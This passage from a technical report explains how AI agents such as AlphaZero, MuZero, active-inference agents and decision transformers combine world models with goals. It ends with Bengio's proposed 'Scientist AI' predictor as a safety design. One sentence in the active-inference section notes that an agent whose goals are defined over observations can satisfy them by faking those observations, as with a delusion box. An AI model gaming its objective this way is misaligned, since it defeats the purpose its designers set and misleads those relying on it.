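where the sum runs over all moves b in position s. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that took move a, and N(s, a) is the number of those simulations. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network recommends, but it shrinks as the search tries them.

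Suppose there are two legal moves and c is 1. Move A wins a pawn, and the network gives it a probability of 0.8. Move B looks dull and gets 0.2. But after A, the opponent has a reply that traps the queen.

| Simulation | Total for A | Total for B | Move tried | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie broken by the network) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A, then the queen trap | −0.6 |
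| 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.57 | B | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.48 | B | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.51 | B | 0.4 |

The second simulation reaches the trap, and A's average drops from 0.2 to −0.2, so the search tries B, which keeps getting good evaluations. After six simulations, the search has tried B four times and A twice. In a serious game, AlphaZero would play B, the move with the most visits.

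### Training the shortcut

AlphaZero plays games against itself and stores three things for each position: the position, the proportion of simulations that went to each move, and the final result. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. Here z is the result of the game, πₐ is the proportion of simulations that began with move a, and pₐ is the network's probability for that move. In the example, the second part of this expression is 1.15 when the network gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It reaches its minimum of 0.64 when the network gives them 1/3 and 2/3, as the search did.

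This is called distillation. The next time a similar position comes up, the network recommends B straight away, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. The deeper search produces better targets for the network, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and ran 1,600 simulations for each move. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

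The network learns which move the search chose but not why. If a rule change made the queen trap illegal, an engineer could correct AlphaZero's world model by editing that rule, and the search would stop finding the trap. The network would still give B a high probability until it had more training. A long search could override this, because the exploration term for B shrinks as the search visits B more often. But v would also be out of date, and the search depends on v wherever it stops before the end of the game.

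### Playing with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured how well AlphaGo Zero's network plays without search. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it played the move its network rated most probable, without searching, its rating was 3,055. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four, so a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would almost never beat the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

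Later chess networks play very well without search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and others at Google DeepMind trained one on 10 million games, using the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the value of every legal move. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Its skill still came from search, because Stockfish had used search to produce the estimates. When several moves looked almost certain to win, the network could switch from one plan to another without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

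The network also makes search more efficient. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. Its policy had already ruled out most of the moves that Stockfish spent time on.

### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, isn't given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the learned model that replaces them, which has three parts. A representation network turns what the program observes into a *hidden state*, a large set of numbers. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network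 does. MuZero searches the way AlphaZero does, but through hidden states instead of real positions.

During training, MuZero runs its model five steps ahead along a sequence of actions it actually took. Training then reduces the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy at each step. It doesn't compare the model's hidden states with the real board or screen, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't help with those three predictions.

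MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, its model remained useful in searches of ten seconds per move, although searches during training took about a tenth of a second. More search helped much less in Atari, where scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played the Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

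### When the goal changes

Rewards and values depend on the goal, so MuZero's goal influences what its world model represents. Suppose a courier learns its model this way. It earns 10 for arriving on time and 4 for arriving late, and can take the towpath or the high street. Parcels often get wet on the towpath, but nobody minds. Later, customers start to object, and a wet parcel lowers utility by 6.

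| Route | Chance of being on time | Chance of a wet parcel | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towpath | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| High street | 0.7 | 0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The courier should switch to the high street. But wet and dry parcels used to earn the same reward, so training didn't require the model to distinguish them, and it may have given them the same hidden state. If it did, an engineer has nowhere to subtract the 6, even with full access to the model. The courier then has to learn the new scores from experience, much as it would with cached values.

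Researchers describe what such a model gets right as *value equivalence*. A learned model P̂ is value-equivalent to the real world P, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same expected reward and the same expected next value for all of them. When the rewards already agree, this means that

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

for the actions a that those policies take and for each value function V in the set. If an action really leads to states worth 10 and 4 with equal probability, a model that always predicts a state worth 7 passes this test. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses the idea to explain why MuZero's training works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a small model can be good enough for a restricted set of policies and value functions even if it is a poor model of the environment in general. A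 new goal brings in new value functions, which may lie outside that set.

### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero's model isn't fully accurate even for the goal it was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, 30 trained to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 trained to play the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The predictions were very accurate one step ahead but got worse with each further step. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later.

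To see how much planning the models could support, He and colleagues removed the policy's recommendations from the search, so that it considered all actions equally. They also replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. The search still worked in the pole task, but far less well than with a perfect model, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. When they restored the policy's recommendations, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

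MuZero's policy saves time and also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the learned model is more accurate. AlphaZero doesn't need this second benefit. A change of goal is even harder for MuZero to handle, because the new goal may call for actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least reliable for those actions.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked at the hidden states more directly by training a *decoder*, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. They tried it on Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games. The board-game pictures stayed accurate for several steps and then blurred. The Atari pictures were worse, with the ball missing in Breakout and the ghosts smudged in Ms. Pacman, and errors grew quickly once the model ran beyond the five steps used in training. MuZero still played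 well because planning made up for many of the errors, although very large searches could make it play worse.

The hidden state may contain information about the ball even when the ball is missing from the decoded image. The ball covers only a few pixels, so the decoder could leave it out with little loss of accuracy. On the other hand, Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of MuZero, which pushed the hidden states to retain more of the picture. An ordinary MuZero model may retain less.

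### Models that predict observations

Engineers can instead train a world model to predict what the agent will observe. Dreamer agents, for example, learn hidden states from which a decoder can reconstruct the camera image. A courier with such a model would have to represent wet cardboard whether or not anyone cared about it, and its designers could add a preference about it later.

Models that predict observations use much of their capacity on details that don't matter, such as moving leaves, and may still miss a small object that matters. Their predictions can also look realistic but be physically wrong. Learning to predict observations doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with new goals either. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) reports experiments adding training objectives of this general kind to MuZero. The added objectives helped MuZero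 play new levels of familiar games, but did not always help with new robot tasks.

Dreamer trains a policy on imagined experience from its world model, then uses that policy to act without planning. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such a policy can retain the model's biases after it has stopped using the model. An engineer who corrected the model would therefore also have to retrain the policy.

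### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an agent that keeps its predictions and preferences in separate modules. A world model predicts the results of possible actions. An *intrinsic cost* module, which training never changes, measures how bad a predicted state is. A trainable *critic* estimates the costs beyond the point where the prediction stops. An *actor* proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest total cost.

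LeCun's agent can act in two modes. In the slow mode, it uses its world model and costs to search for a good plan. In the fast mode, a policy maps perception directly to action. The agent has only one world model, which it can use for only one demanding task at a time, so LeCun suggests training the fast policy to reproduce plans from the slow mode. As with AlphaZero, this saves planning effort but creates direct links from perception to action.

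The critic is a cached value that can become outdated if the world changes. The fixed cost module has a different weakness, because its input is the world model's representation of a predicted state, which changes as the model learns. Like the belief-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues discussed, the module can therefore start to assign the wrong costs unless the designers also stabilise its inputs.

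LeCun's world model predicts an abstract representation of the future instead of every pixel. Such a model can make perfect predictions and still be useless if it gives every situation the same representation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes LeWorldModel, a recent system that prevents this by training its representations toward a standard bell-shaped distribution. LeWorldModel learns how actions change the representation and can use what it learns to plan.

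The best-known robot test of these ideas came from Mahmoud Assran and others at Meta in 2025. They trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then taught it the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The robot was given a picture of the desired result and planned movements that the model predicted would lead to a representation close to the picture's. In laboratories new to it, the robot picked up objects and put them in the right place in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. Each action took about 16 seconds to plan, and for these longer tasks people also supplied pictures of intermediate steps. The robot's only preference was to match a picture, so the experiment tested LeCun's world model and slow mode, but not his cost module, his critic or the training of a fast policy.

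### Describing and prescribing

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, argues that a world model is descriptive and a planner is normative. The model estimates how the world would change under each action, and the planner chooses an action to achieve an objective. If researchers don't separate the two, they can't tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search. They also can't use one model with several planners, or replace the model in an agent and see what changes. Chu and colleagues accept that the two parts are trained together in many agents, but think their roles remain distinct.

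Zhu emphasises how closely the roles are related and argues that they don't require separate models. If h is the agent's history, g is its task, a is an action and o is the next observation, the rules of probability give

P(a, o | h, g) = P(a | h, g) × P(o | h, a, g).

On the right, P(a | h, g) is a policy and P(o | h, a, g) is a world model. A single network that learns to predict actions and observations together therefore learns both. Suppose it learns from records of couriers who took the bridge on 75% of their trips and the ford on the rest.

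| | On time | Late | Parcel ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Ford | 0.225 | 0 | 0.025 |

The sum of a row is the probability that a courier takes that route. Dividing each entry in the row by that sum gives the probability of each outcome on that route, such as a 0.8 chance of arriving on time when taking the bridge.

Robotics researchers have built networks that combine the roles in this way. Predicting video gives these networks much more to learn from than the handful of numbers that describe a robot's movements. Zhu reports that one of these systems, Fast-WAM, performs competitively even without predicting future images before it acts. Its world modelling may therefore help mainly by improving what the network learns in training. Such an agent has a world model but doesn't use it to reason about consequences when it acts.

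The two positions are compatible, because Chu and colleagues distinguish two roles and Zhu describes how one network could fill both. But sharing a network makes it harder to correct one role without changing the other. In the table, an engineer can keep the consequences and replace the couriers' habits with a new utility function. In a trained network, both sets of probabilities depend on the same weights, so an edit meant for the predictions may also change the policy.

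### Planning with a faulty model

Planning can turn small errors in a model into bad decisions, because a planner picks the action with the best predicted result, which may look best only because the model overestimates it. Suppose a courier has ten routes, each really worth 6, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 7.5, or about 8.5 if there are 100 routes. A wider search therefore tends to overestimate the chosen route by more, unless the model improves too. This may partly explain why very large searches can make MuZero play worse.

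Errors also build up over time. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, derive a limit on how far a model's estimate of an action's value can be from the truth. If the model's rewards are exact, each step earns between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability of any event after one step is off by at most ε, the limit over H steps is

½ × H × (H − 1) × ε.

With ε at 0.01, this comes to 0.45 over ten steps, in which the agent could earn at most 10. Over 100 steps it comes to 49.5 out of a possible 100. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out.

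Overall accuracy doesn't determine whether a model is good enough for a particular decision. If two routes are worth 7.00 and 7.01, a tiny error can reverse the choice between them. A model can also predict the wrong next state every time and still give every policy its correct value, if the predicted and actual states are worth the same.

When a plan fails, the failure may not show whether the model or the planner was at fault. Suppose the best possible courier would score 10 and the actual courier scores 6. If its planner would have scored 9 with a perfect model, the faulty model lost it 3 points and the planner's limitations lost it 1. But if the planner would have scored only 7 with a perfect model, the planner lost 3 points and the model lost 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that watching the agent, even for an unlimited number of trips, can't always distinguish such cases, because the difference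 may lie in actions that the agent never tries. This limits what an engineer gains from Chu and colleagues' distinction, since having separate parts makes it possible to test each one but doesn't remove the need for those tests.

Zhu and colleagues propose that an agent should depart from its usual behaviour only when the model predicts an improvement larger than its possible error. Suppose the model estimates the value of a new route at 9 and the usual one at 7. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.5, the new route is better by at least 1, and the courier should take it. If each could be wrong by up to 1.5, the new route might be worse by 1, so the courier should keep to the usual route and collect more evidence. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the improvement, so an improvement half as large takes about four times as many to confirm. The rule resembles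 the proposal that animals give control to the less uncertain of two systems, but it also depends on how much the agent stands to gain.

They tested the rule on three sets of tasks in which language models had to call software tools correctly. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that two small models completed.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 63.5 | 74.0 |
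| Always follow the world model | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Follow it only when the check allows | 91.6 | 92.0 |

On average, agents did worse when they always followed the world model than when they had none. Always following the same world model lowered Llama's success rate from 69% to 23% on one set of tasks but raised it by about 2 and 7 percentage points on the other two. With the check, both language models did better on all three sets than without a world model.

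## Active inference and agents that act on predictions of success

In the designs described so far, an agent's beliefs are probabilities and its preferences are utilities, rewards or costs. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience developed mainly by Karl Friston, represents both as probabilities. The agent has one distribution over the observations it predicts and another over the observations it prefers, and acts to bring about the preferred ones. Decision transformers, a type of AI agent from 2021, predict which action would accompany success and take it, without a distribution over preferred observations.

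### Expected free energy

Active inference starts from perception. The *surprise* of an observation x is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability the agent gave it in advance. A probability of 0.5 means a surprise of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 means 4.61. When x arrives, the agent adopts the belief q about the hidden state z of the world that has the lowest *variational free energy*,

F = D(q ‖ p(z | x)) − ln p(x).

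Here D(q ‖ r) = Σ q ln(q/r) is the divergence between the distributions q and r, which is zero only if they are the same. The agent can't change the surprise of something it has already observed, so it can lower F only by moving q closer to p(z | x), the belief that exact reasoning would give.

Action can also change which observations arrive. In the version that *Math for AI safety* presents, a goal distribution g records which observations the agent would like to receive. If nearly all of g is on a body temperature of 37°C, the agent finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent scores each policy π by its *expected free energy*,

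G(π) = Σ E[−ln g(x)] − Σ I(z; x), summed over time steps,

and picks a policy with a low score. The first term is low when the predicted observations are ones that g favours. The second, I(z; x), is the amount the agent expects an observation to tell it about the hidden state.

Suppose the courier can stay in the depot or go and look at a sign that shows whether the bridge is open, which it thinks has a 50% chance of being true. Its g assigns 0.15 to the view of the depot and 0.1 to each of the sign's two messages. Staying scores −ln 0.15 = 1.90 and looking scores −ln 0.1 − ln 2 = 1.61, so the courier looks because that has the lower score. A courier that maximised expected utility would look only if the message might change a later choice, but this one would look even if it had nothing to deliver across the river. An agent that values information directly doesn't have to plan far enough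 ahead to work out how it would use the information.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) extends variational free energy to future observations in what it argues is the natural way. The resulting formula has an information term with the opposite sign from the one in expected free energy, so an agent minimising that formula would avoid learning. The curiosity of active inference agents therefore comes from the choice of expected free energy, not from minimising free energy as such. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that definitions also differ in which part of the agent's model the preferences replace. In practice, according to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), most methods use specialised procedures such as tree search to find a good policy. These agents reason about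 consequences by predicting the results of their options and then scoring them, with a bonus for information.

### Turning utilities into probabilities

Any bounded utility function on observations can take the form of a goal distribution. We set

g(x) = exp(U(x)) / Σ exp(U(x′)),

so that U(x) equals ln g(x) plus a constant. The courier's utilities of 10, 4 and −20 become probabilities of about 0.9975 for arriving on time, 0.0025 for arriving late and one in ten trillion for ruining the parcel. These are not forecasts, since the courier still thinks it has a 0.2 chance of being late by the bridge. The expected value of ln g is −1.20 for the bridge and −3.00 for the ford, a gap of 1.8, exactly as with the original utilities.

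An agent that maximises expected ln g is therefore an ordinary expected utility maximiser. But an agent can also try to make the distribution of its observations match g. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) contrasts the two aims. Suppose g gives 0.8 to one observation and 0.2 to another, and the agent can either have the first for certain or take a lottery that yields the two with those same probabilities.

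| What the agent does | Certainty | Lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected ln g | −0.22 | −0.50 | certainty |
| Minimises divergence from g | 0.22 | 0 | lottery |
| Minimises expected free energy, if the lottery is pure noise | 0.22 | 0.50 | certainty |
| Minimises expected free energy, if the result reveals a hidden state | 0.22 | 0 | lottery |

The maximiser takes the probability of 0.2 to mean that the second observation is worse, whereas the matcher aims to get that observation one time in five. An agent that minimises expected free energy can behave like either, depending on how much it would learn.

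Matching also makes the agent's behaviour depend on the unit of utility. Doubling all utilities never changes what an expected utility maximiser does, but here it would change g to roughly 0.94 and 0.06, so the matcher would look for a different lottery.

Millidge and colleagues think that matching could explain a known pattern in human choice. When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10%, people often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time, which lowers their success rate from 90% to 82%. But matching produces this behavior only if a person's g gives winning a probability of 0.82. Someone whose g gave winning a probability of 0.9 or more would always choose the better option.

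Because g is defined over observations, the agent can also satisfy it by faking them, like the goal-seeking agent with a delusion box. The information term gives some protection, for the same reason that a knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, but a strong enough preference for the faked observation would outweigh that term.

### The dark room

A long-standing objection to the theory is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of this objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise.

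Defenders usually reply that surprise is relative to a model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, animals have innate and learned expectations, such as not going hungry, that would make a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* acknowledges that a bat might not find such a stay surprising.

This reply works only if some of the "expectations" are not forecasts. Someone who has spent a year locked in a dark room can accurately predict another day of darkness. If they acted only on that forecast, they would have no reason to leave when the door opened. They leave because they still favour daylight, which a year of darkness has not changed. The agent therefore needs a second distribution, separate from its forecasts, that this evidence does not revise.

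If the agent measures expected surprise against its own forecast instead of the preference distribution g, a dark room scores 0 and a street with eight equally likely sights scores 2.08, so the agent picks the room. If it uses a g that gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each sight 0.1, the room scores 4.61 and the street 2.30, so it picks the street.

Not everyone in the field describes preferences as separate from beliefs. *Hierarchical Active Inference* says that the theory does not represent an outcome's value separately but absorbs it into prior beliefs. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, analyses desire as a kind of inference and responds to critics who say that desire is too unlike belief to fit the theory by arguing that the dichotomy is unnecessary. Millidge and colleagues instead add a "desire distribution" from outside, because Bayesian inference by itself contains no goals.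 An engineer can then edit the agent's goals without changing its forecasts, so preferences written as probabilities remain as separate from beliefs as those written as utilities. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* similarly concludes that the important difference between theories is how they combine predictions and goals to produce action, not whether they use utilities or probabilities.

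### Movements that begin as predictions

Active inference combines beliefs and preferences much more tightly in its account of movement. In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) propose that the brain moves the body by giving the spinal cord a prediction of the signals that sensors in the muscles and joints are about to send. The spinal cord compares the prediction with the actual signals, and the difference drives the muscle until the two match. This reflex makes the prediction true, whereas in vision the brain corrects a prediction that doesn't match the senses. On the conventional view of movement, the brain instead works out which commands would produce a desired movement and sends them to the muscles.

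Suppose an elbow is bent at 90° and the brain predicts 60°. If the reflex removes half the error in each cycle, the elbow moves to 75°, then 67.5°, then about 64°. The strength of the reflex depends on the *precision* of the prediction, meaning the confidence attached to it. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, suggest that excessive precision explains the exaggerated reflexes that often follow a stroke.

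Of the cases in this report, this one comes closest to a belief that causes action directly. The prediction of 60° is false when the brain sends it, and the arm moves because it is false. Correcting it to the actual angle, 90°, would stop the movement. The prediction resembles Millikan's example of the hen's food call, which both describes and directs. Parr and colleagues mention Ouija boards, where a strong enough expectation that the pointer will move can move it.

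The evidence for the account is mostly anatomical. Adams and colleagues argue that the connections descending from the motor cortex resemble the ones that carry predictions in the visual system, not the ones that drive activity. The motor cortex also has few cells in the layer that receives error signals in many other areas, which fits the idea that the spinal cord handles most of the errors. But the same signal could be described as a command that sets the target of a reflex, and Parr and colleagues consider several older theories of movement largely compatible with theirs. They also suggest that circuits deeper in the brain select among alternative plans before the motor cortex sends its predictions. A person may therefore reach for a cup because of what they expect and want from it, with the direct link from prediction to movement covering only the last stage.

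### Decision transformers

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built agents that choose actions by prediction alone. They labelled each step in recordings of other agents with its *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each action from the return-to-go, the situation and the recent history. To use the network, a person enters a starting situation and a desired return, say 10. The agent takes the action the network predicts. If it earns a reward of 3, it lowers the target to 7 and predicts the next action.

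In one demonstration, the agent learned from recordings of random walks on a network of points, with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal. When given the highest possible return as its target, it produced shortest paths, although it had seen no expert demonstrations. The approach was competitive with a leading method based on cached values on three of four Atari games and far behind it on the fourth.

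A decision transformer has no utility function, and it doesn't compare the predicted outcomes of different actions. Its target return isn't quite a preference either, because an agent given a low target will try to play badly. If late parcels became unacceptable, an engineer could not express this by changing the target, because the recorded returns would still count a late delivery as worth 4. The engineer would have to relabel the recordings and retrain the network.

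### Counting on luck

Suppose a safe act always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The recordings contain 100 choices of each. Ten of the gambles returned 10, and no safe act did. An agent asked for a return of 10 therefore predicts a gamble every time, and earns 1 on average instead of 5. More data wouldn't help, because the prediction is correct: whoever got 10 had gambled. In symbols, the network learns

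P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) × P(R | s, a),

which favours actions that make the return R likely relative to other actions, whatever else those actions may lead to.

Asking for 5 would solve this problem, but only someone who had already compared the average returns would know to ask for it. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) says that users generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return. Even the right target may not be enough. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task in which one action always returns 1, and a gamble sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5. Among recordings with a return of 1, a third are gambles. An agent asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

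Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a goal only if selecting the recordings that achieved it leaves the apparent behaviour of the world unchanged. The gamble fails this condition because it always wins in the recordings with a return of 10. Selecting recordings by outcome applies the motivated-reasoning formula from the courier's case in its most extreme form, with a weight of 1 for the desired outcome and 0 for all others. The problem rarely showed up in the standard tests because they involve little chance.

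Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe two more failures. In one, a network is trained on recordings of a trader who knows which way a share price will move, but the recordings show only the trades and the profits. The network buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way, because every trade in its training data made one. It treats its own trade as evidence of which way the price will move, as the trader's was, although it lacks the trader's knowledge.

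The other failure makes agents too cautious. Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the recordings come from players who chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won. The network therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Its forecast is accurate for the recorded players but underestimates the network's own chance of winning after a diamond, because the network would play perfectly from there.

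### Repairs

Paster and colleagues' own fix, ESPER, groups recordings so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict chance events. It then replaces each recording's return with its group's average. In the example, the safe acts would form a group with an average of 5 and the gambles a group with an average of 1, so an agent asked for a return of 5 would choose a safe act. The table compares the best results of three methods on tasks involving chance, where 1 is the highest possible average.

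| Task | Decision transformer | Cached values | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other methods that replace the recorded return with a learned value, or use learned values to steer training towards better actions.

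Another fix is to change what counts as success. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating the actions that led to a yes-or-no success never lowers the chance of that success. The gambling agent fails because "a return of 10" is the wrong definition of success. Russo suggests scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labelling each recording a success with probability equal to its scaled return. Half of the safe acts then count as successes, compared with a tenth of the gambles. An agent that imitates the successes plays safe five times in six, and after another round of recording and imitation, 25 times in 26.

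This method is slow when actions differ little. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round moves the agent only 1% of the way from choosing at random to always choosing the better one. A high threshold for success can speed up learning, which helps explain why people use one. In Russo's example with one reliably good option and 99 erratic ones, fairly high thresholds worked better than the faithful labels, but very high ones favoured the erratic options.

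Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the network on recordings of its own actions. In the card game, its success rate rises from 67% to 75%, then 83%, then 90% over three rounds, because the recorded players who start with a diamond now know how to continue. Douglas and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit. Retraining would not correct for the gambling agent's bad target, however, since gambling is the best way to get exactly 10.

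### Goals as models of a desired world

Richard Ngo's forum post *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes replacing utility functions with *goal-models*, which represent how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world model represents how it is. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may know in detail how every part of a cathedral should fit together, but be unable to say whether a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another. Ngo compares this to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

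Ngo calls the idea inchoate and accepts that steering works best near the goal. A school student who hopes to run a large company, for example, is far from the goal and has to choose between plans by their chances of success. Ngo suggests that people make such choices to maintain an identity, such as "I'm successful", and may avoid evidence against it. One commenter asked where identities come from and why some are preferable to others. The reply was that they fit earlier identities and ultimately derive from what the brain has rewarded. This brings back the kind of score that goal-models were meant to replace.

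Another commenter offered decision transformers as a toy version of the idea, but noted that they don't model causality and don't reliably pick the action most likely to produce the desired outcome. A courier choosing a route also can't tell from a detailed picture of a parcel arriving on time whether a 0.2 chance of lateness is worse than a 0.1 chance of ruin. The courier has to know how bad each miss would be, which the rocket doesn't calculate.

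### Wishful forecasts

In March 2026, another writer on the forum argued that goals do harm when they influence how people imagine the future. People who cling to an outcome may refuse to think through futures without it, or treat those futures as unlikely, and so be unprepared when one arrives. The writer recommends forecasting as neutrally as possible and applying preferences only to the choice at hand. The argument is based on informal observations of the writer and other people, without measurements, so it is better evidence that the pattern occurs than of how common or harmful it is.

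*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) offers a way to model this pattern. In standard active inference, preferences cover observations or states of the world. The paper extends them to the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can prefer to keep a belief and weigh that preference against the evidence. A courier that preferred to believe it was punctual would keep overestimating its chance of arriving on time by the bridge, even after a run of late deliveries.

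No agent can examine every future, so the advice to keep goals out of forecasting needs an exception: goals can guide which futures an agent examines. AlphaZero's goal influences which futures its search examines, but not the rules it uses to work out what each move leads to. The forum writer describes the mistake of treating a future as improbable because one would rather not examine it.

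## Scientist AI and a predictor with no stake in outcomes

One way to keep goals out of forecasts is to build a forecaster that has no goals and leave all decisions to something else. Hibbard's two-stage design did this while an agent was learning. Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to make the separation permanent in a system they call *Scientist AI*.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the idea without equations, proposing an AI that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They expected the system to help human scientists, check actions proposed by other AI systems, and assist research on building more capable AI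 safely.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of this outline into definitions and a theorem. They focus on the *Predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the system.

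### Recording who said what

Before training, software labels the source material, a step that Bengio and colleagues call *contextualisation*. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the true statement that the Society made this claim in 2025. The Predictor must still assign a probability to the claim itself.

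Suppose a courier needs to know whether the bridge is open, and begins by thinking it equally likely to be open or closed. A driver says it is open, which drivers do 90% of the time when it is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. A ferry company says it is closed, which it does 90% of the time when that is true and 80% of the time when it isn't, because it wants passengers. The probability that the bridge is open is then

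(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.8.

If the ferry company printed its advertisement a hundred times, a system that learned to reproduce text would see "closed" far more often than "open". The Predictor's estimate should stay at 0.8, because the company's wish for passengers explains all the copies.

In general, the Predictor Q should approximate the *Bayesian posterior*

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

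where y is the statement, x is the context, Dₙ is the labelled dataset and P₀ is the probability before seeing any data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on such inputs and not on what giving the answers would bring about. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. For harder questions, a component called the *Explainer* proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and uses them to reach its answer.

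The training objective has a single optimum, the posterior, so more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this would make Scientist AI safer, whereas they saw evidence that existing AI systems become less safe with more computing power.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues call training *consequence-invariant* if no training signal rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers.

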